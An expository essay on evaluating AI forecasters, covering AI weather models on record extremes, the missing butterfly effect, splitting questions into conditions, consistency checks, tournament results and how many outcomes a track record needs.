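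Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 °C or 42 °C, and the record is 41 °C. A model trained to minimize squared error will forecast the average, 40 °C. If researchers look only at days that broke the record, this model's forecasts are always 2 °C too low, while a model that forecasts 42 °C every day looks perfect. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model on weather records set in 2022. The physics-based model tended to do better when they counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better under scores that also penalised false alarms. The AI models missed more records, and the physics-based model raised more false alarms. One of the scores penalises a false alarm three times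 as heavily as a comparable miss. A city that can open cooling centres cheaply might want the opposite weighting, so even checking forecasts against outcomes can require a value judgment.

Later tests used AI models that produce ensembles, so they can give a record a 50% chance, whereas a single forecast can only predict that it will or won't happen. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that four such models beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at almost every range from two to ten days, though their advantage on wind records faded for larger records and longer ranges. In older single forecasts, changing the dataset that counted as the true weather could reverse the rankings. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, also found a clear AI advantage on record heat, and measurements from weather stations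 confirmed it. Together, these results make it unlikely that AI models generally fail on unprecedented weather, at least for temperature. They are much weaker evidence about rare events such as extreme tropical cyclones.

### Good forecasts without the butterfly effect

Learned models also fail to reproduce one well-established feature of the atmosphere. In their first study, Selz and Craig reduced the starting errors to a thousandth of their usual size. In ICON, these errors grew extremely fast at first, as Lorenz argued they would. In Pangu-Weather, they grew at almost the same slow rate as large errors. After three days, the measure of spread between Pangu-Weather's forecasts was about five orders of magnitude too small.

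The second study tested Pangu-Weather and five other AI models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it came from numerical noise, and in two models it disappeared when the researchers ran them on a different kind of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models designed to produce ensembles, including ECMWF's. Errors spread realistically to larger scales, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales poorly. All three studies started from the same date in June 2021, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had started from different weather.

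*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this flaw and the models' accuracy have the same cause. The training data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A network can learn the average effect of those motions on large weather systems without inheriting their errors. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that advance 24 hours or one hour at a time. Errors in the one-hour version grew more like those in a physical model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version. Part of the drop may simply be because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so its own mistakes can accumulate.

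An overseer who judged the two versions by how realistically they handle small errors would therefore choose the worse forecaster. To predict tomorrow's weather, she should use the one with the better forecasting record. But she might also want to use a model to estimate how much further ahead forecasts could reach with better satellites. Pangu-Weather's behaviour implies that they could reach further ahead without limit as data improve, whereas ICON's implies a limit of about two weeks. Years of accurate daily forecasts are no evidence that there is no limit, because today's starting errors are too large for this difference between the models to affect those forecasts.

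### Splitting a question about human affairs

Nobody has equations like ICON's for elections or epidemics, but a forecaster can still divide a question into parts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch. Asked whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it ran three sub-agents and after five minutes put the chance at 7%. According to its explanation, a halving would require someone to find a treatment that works against more than 200 viruses and get it approved in time, people to use it, and someone to measure the result.

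Splitting a forecast into a chain of conditions makes it easier to criticise, but the total is sensitive to small biases in each probability. If each of four conditions has a 60% chance, all four hold 13% of the time. At 40% each, the total is under 3%. The conditions also affect each other. For example, people are more likely to use a treatment that works very well. Each probability therefore has to assume that the earlier conditions have been met. A chain also describes only one way for the event to happen, so the forecaster has to add the chances of any others.

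Splitting a forecast is most likely to help when there are past cases of the parts but not of the whole. For example, nobody has ever halved the rate of colds, but a forecast of whether someone will can draw on the many drugs that have gone through trials. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that people often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, whereas an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. The writer, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. If he is right, some of the intuition in forecasting was a substitute for explicit analysis that AI can now do quickly.

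A direct test would use the same model and the same information throughout, have the model split a random half of the questions into parts, and compare the two halves' scores once the outcomes are known. Success in a tournament can't replace this test, because the winning systems differ from their rivals in many ways besides whether they split questions.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

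An overseer can also test a forecaster before the outcome is known by asking it related questions. Suppose an AI system gives a 60% chance that a law will pass and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it won't. The two should add up to 100%. Someone who sold the system a 60p bet that pays £1 if the law passes and a 50p bet that pays £1 if it doesn't would collect £1.10 and pay out £1 either way.

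*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) presents ArbitrageForecaster, a program that uses such guaranteed profits to correct a model's answers. In this example, it would change the answers to about 55% and 45%. The corrected answers may still be inconsistent, because when the program is asked about the law not passing, it compares that question with the opposite of "not passing". That opposite may be worded differently from the original question and get a different answer.

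Each check involves only a few forecasts, but complete consistency requires all of them to fit a single set of probabilities covering every combination of outcomes. Thirty yes-or-no events have over a billion combinations, and deciding whether the forecasts fit is NP-hard in general when the events are logically linked. Completely consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A system that gives the law a 5% chance of passing and a 95% chance of failing is consistent but may be badly wrong. An inconsistency, however, proves that at least one forecast is wrong, even when the forecasts are about 2040.

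### AI systems in forecasting tournaments

In February 2026, people were still ahead of AI models on the forecasting platform Metaculus, which projected that AI would overtake its best human forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute concluded that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on its own set of questions. On September 5, an AI system won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

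Telling the Future explains that parity here means the institute could not statistically tell the two groups apart, so one might still be slightly better. It also compares tournament results to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head contests.

Large profits can mislead even more. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Winning sixteen double-or-nothing bets in a row would have earned slightly more, and if 65,536 people tried this at fair odds, one would succeed on average. Preseen also came third in the spring Metaculus cup, which makes pure luck less plausible. Still, an overseer should ask how many others tried before she treats one large profit as a track record.

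### How many outcomes a record needs

The overseer can learn little about a forecast's quality from one outcome. If colds do halve by 2040, the 7% forecast could still have been reasonable, because events with a 7% chance happen about one time in 14. The overseer can learn more by comparing many of the same system's forecasts with their outcomes.

Suppose an AI system gives ten unrelated events a 70% chance each, and six happen. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time in the long run would still see six or fewer happen in 35% of such sets. If the system makes 100 such forecasts and 60 come true, the same forecaster would see 60 or fewer only about 2% of the time. Related events provide less evidence, since forecasts for 100 towns in one heatwave are closer to one test than to 100.

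Judging the risk of a rare disaster takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that the chance of a disaster is no higher than one in 1,000, an overseer needs about 3,000 cases without one. A daily forecast for one city provides that many in about eight years, but a decision made once a year would take about 3,000 years.

The outcome may also come too late. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) points out that forecasters can test weather forecasts every day, but climate models only against years or decades of observations. Climate models can still be accurate, because slow changes in the ocean, land and ice drive the long-term trends, and these are much more predictable than the weather on a given day. If an AI forecaster answers five-year questions, its developers will probably have replaced it before the answers arrive.

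Developers can get results sooner by giving a model only the information available at some past date and asking what happened next. This works if the model didn't learn the answer in training, which is hard to confirm for famous events.

A long record may also cover the wrong kind of question. An overseer might ask how likely an AI system is to cause a serious accident if she approves its release. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions like this than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts told the writer that AI forecasters were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, but that they expected gradual improvement as models get smarter.

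Her own decisions also limit what she can learn. If she refuses to release a system, nobody finds out whether it would have caused an accident, so she can identify mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals. If attackers choose their targets after seeing which systems she approves, even a good record on past approvals may be a poor guide to the next one.
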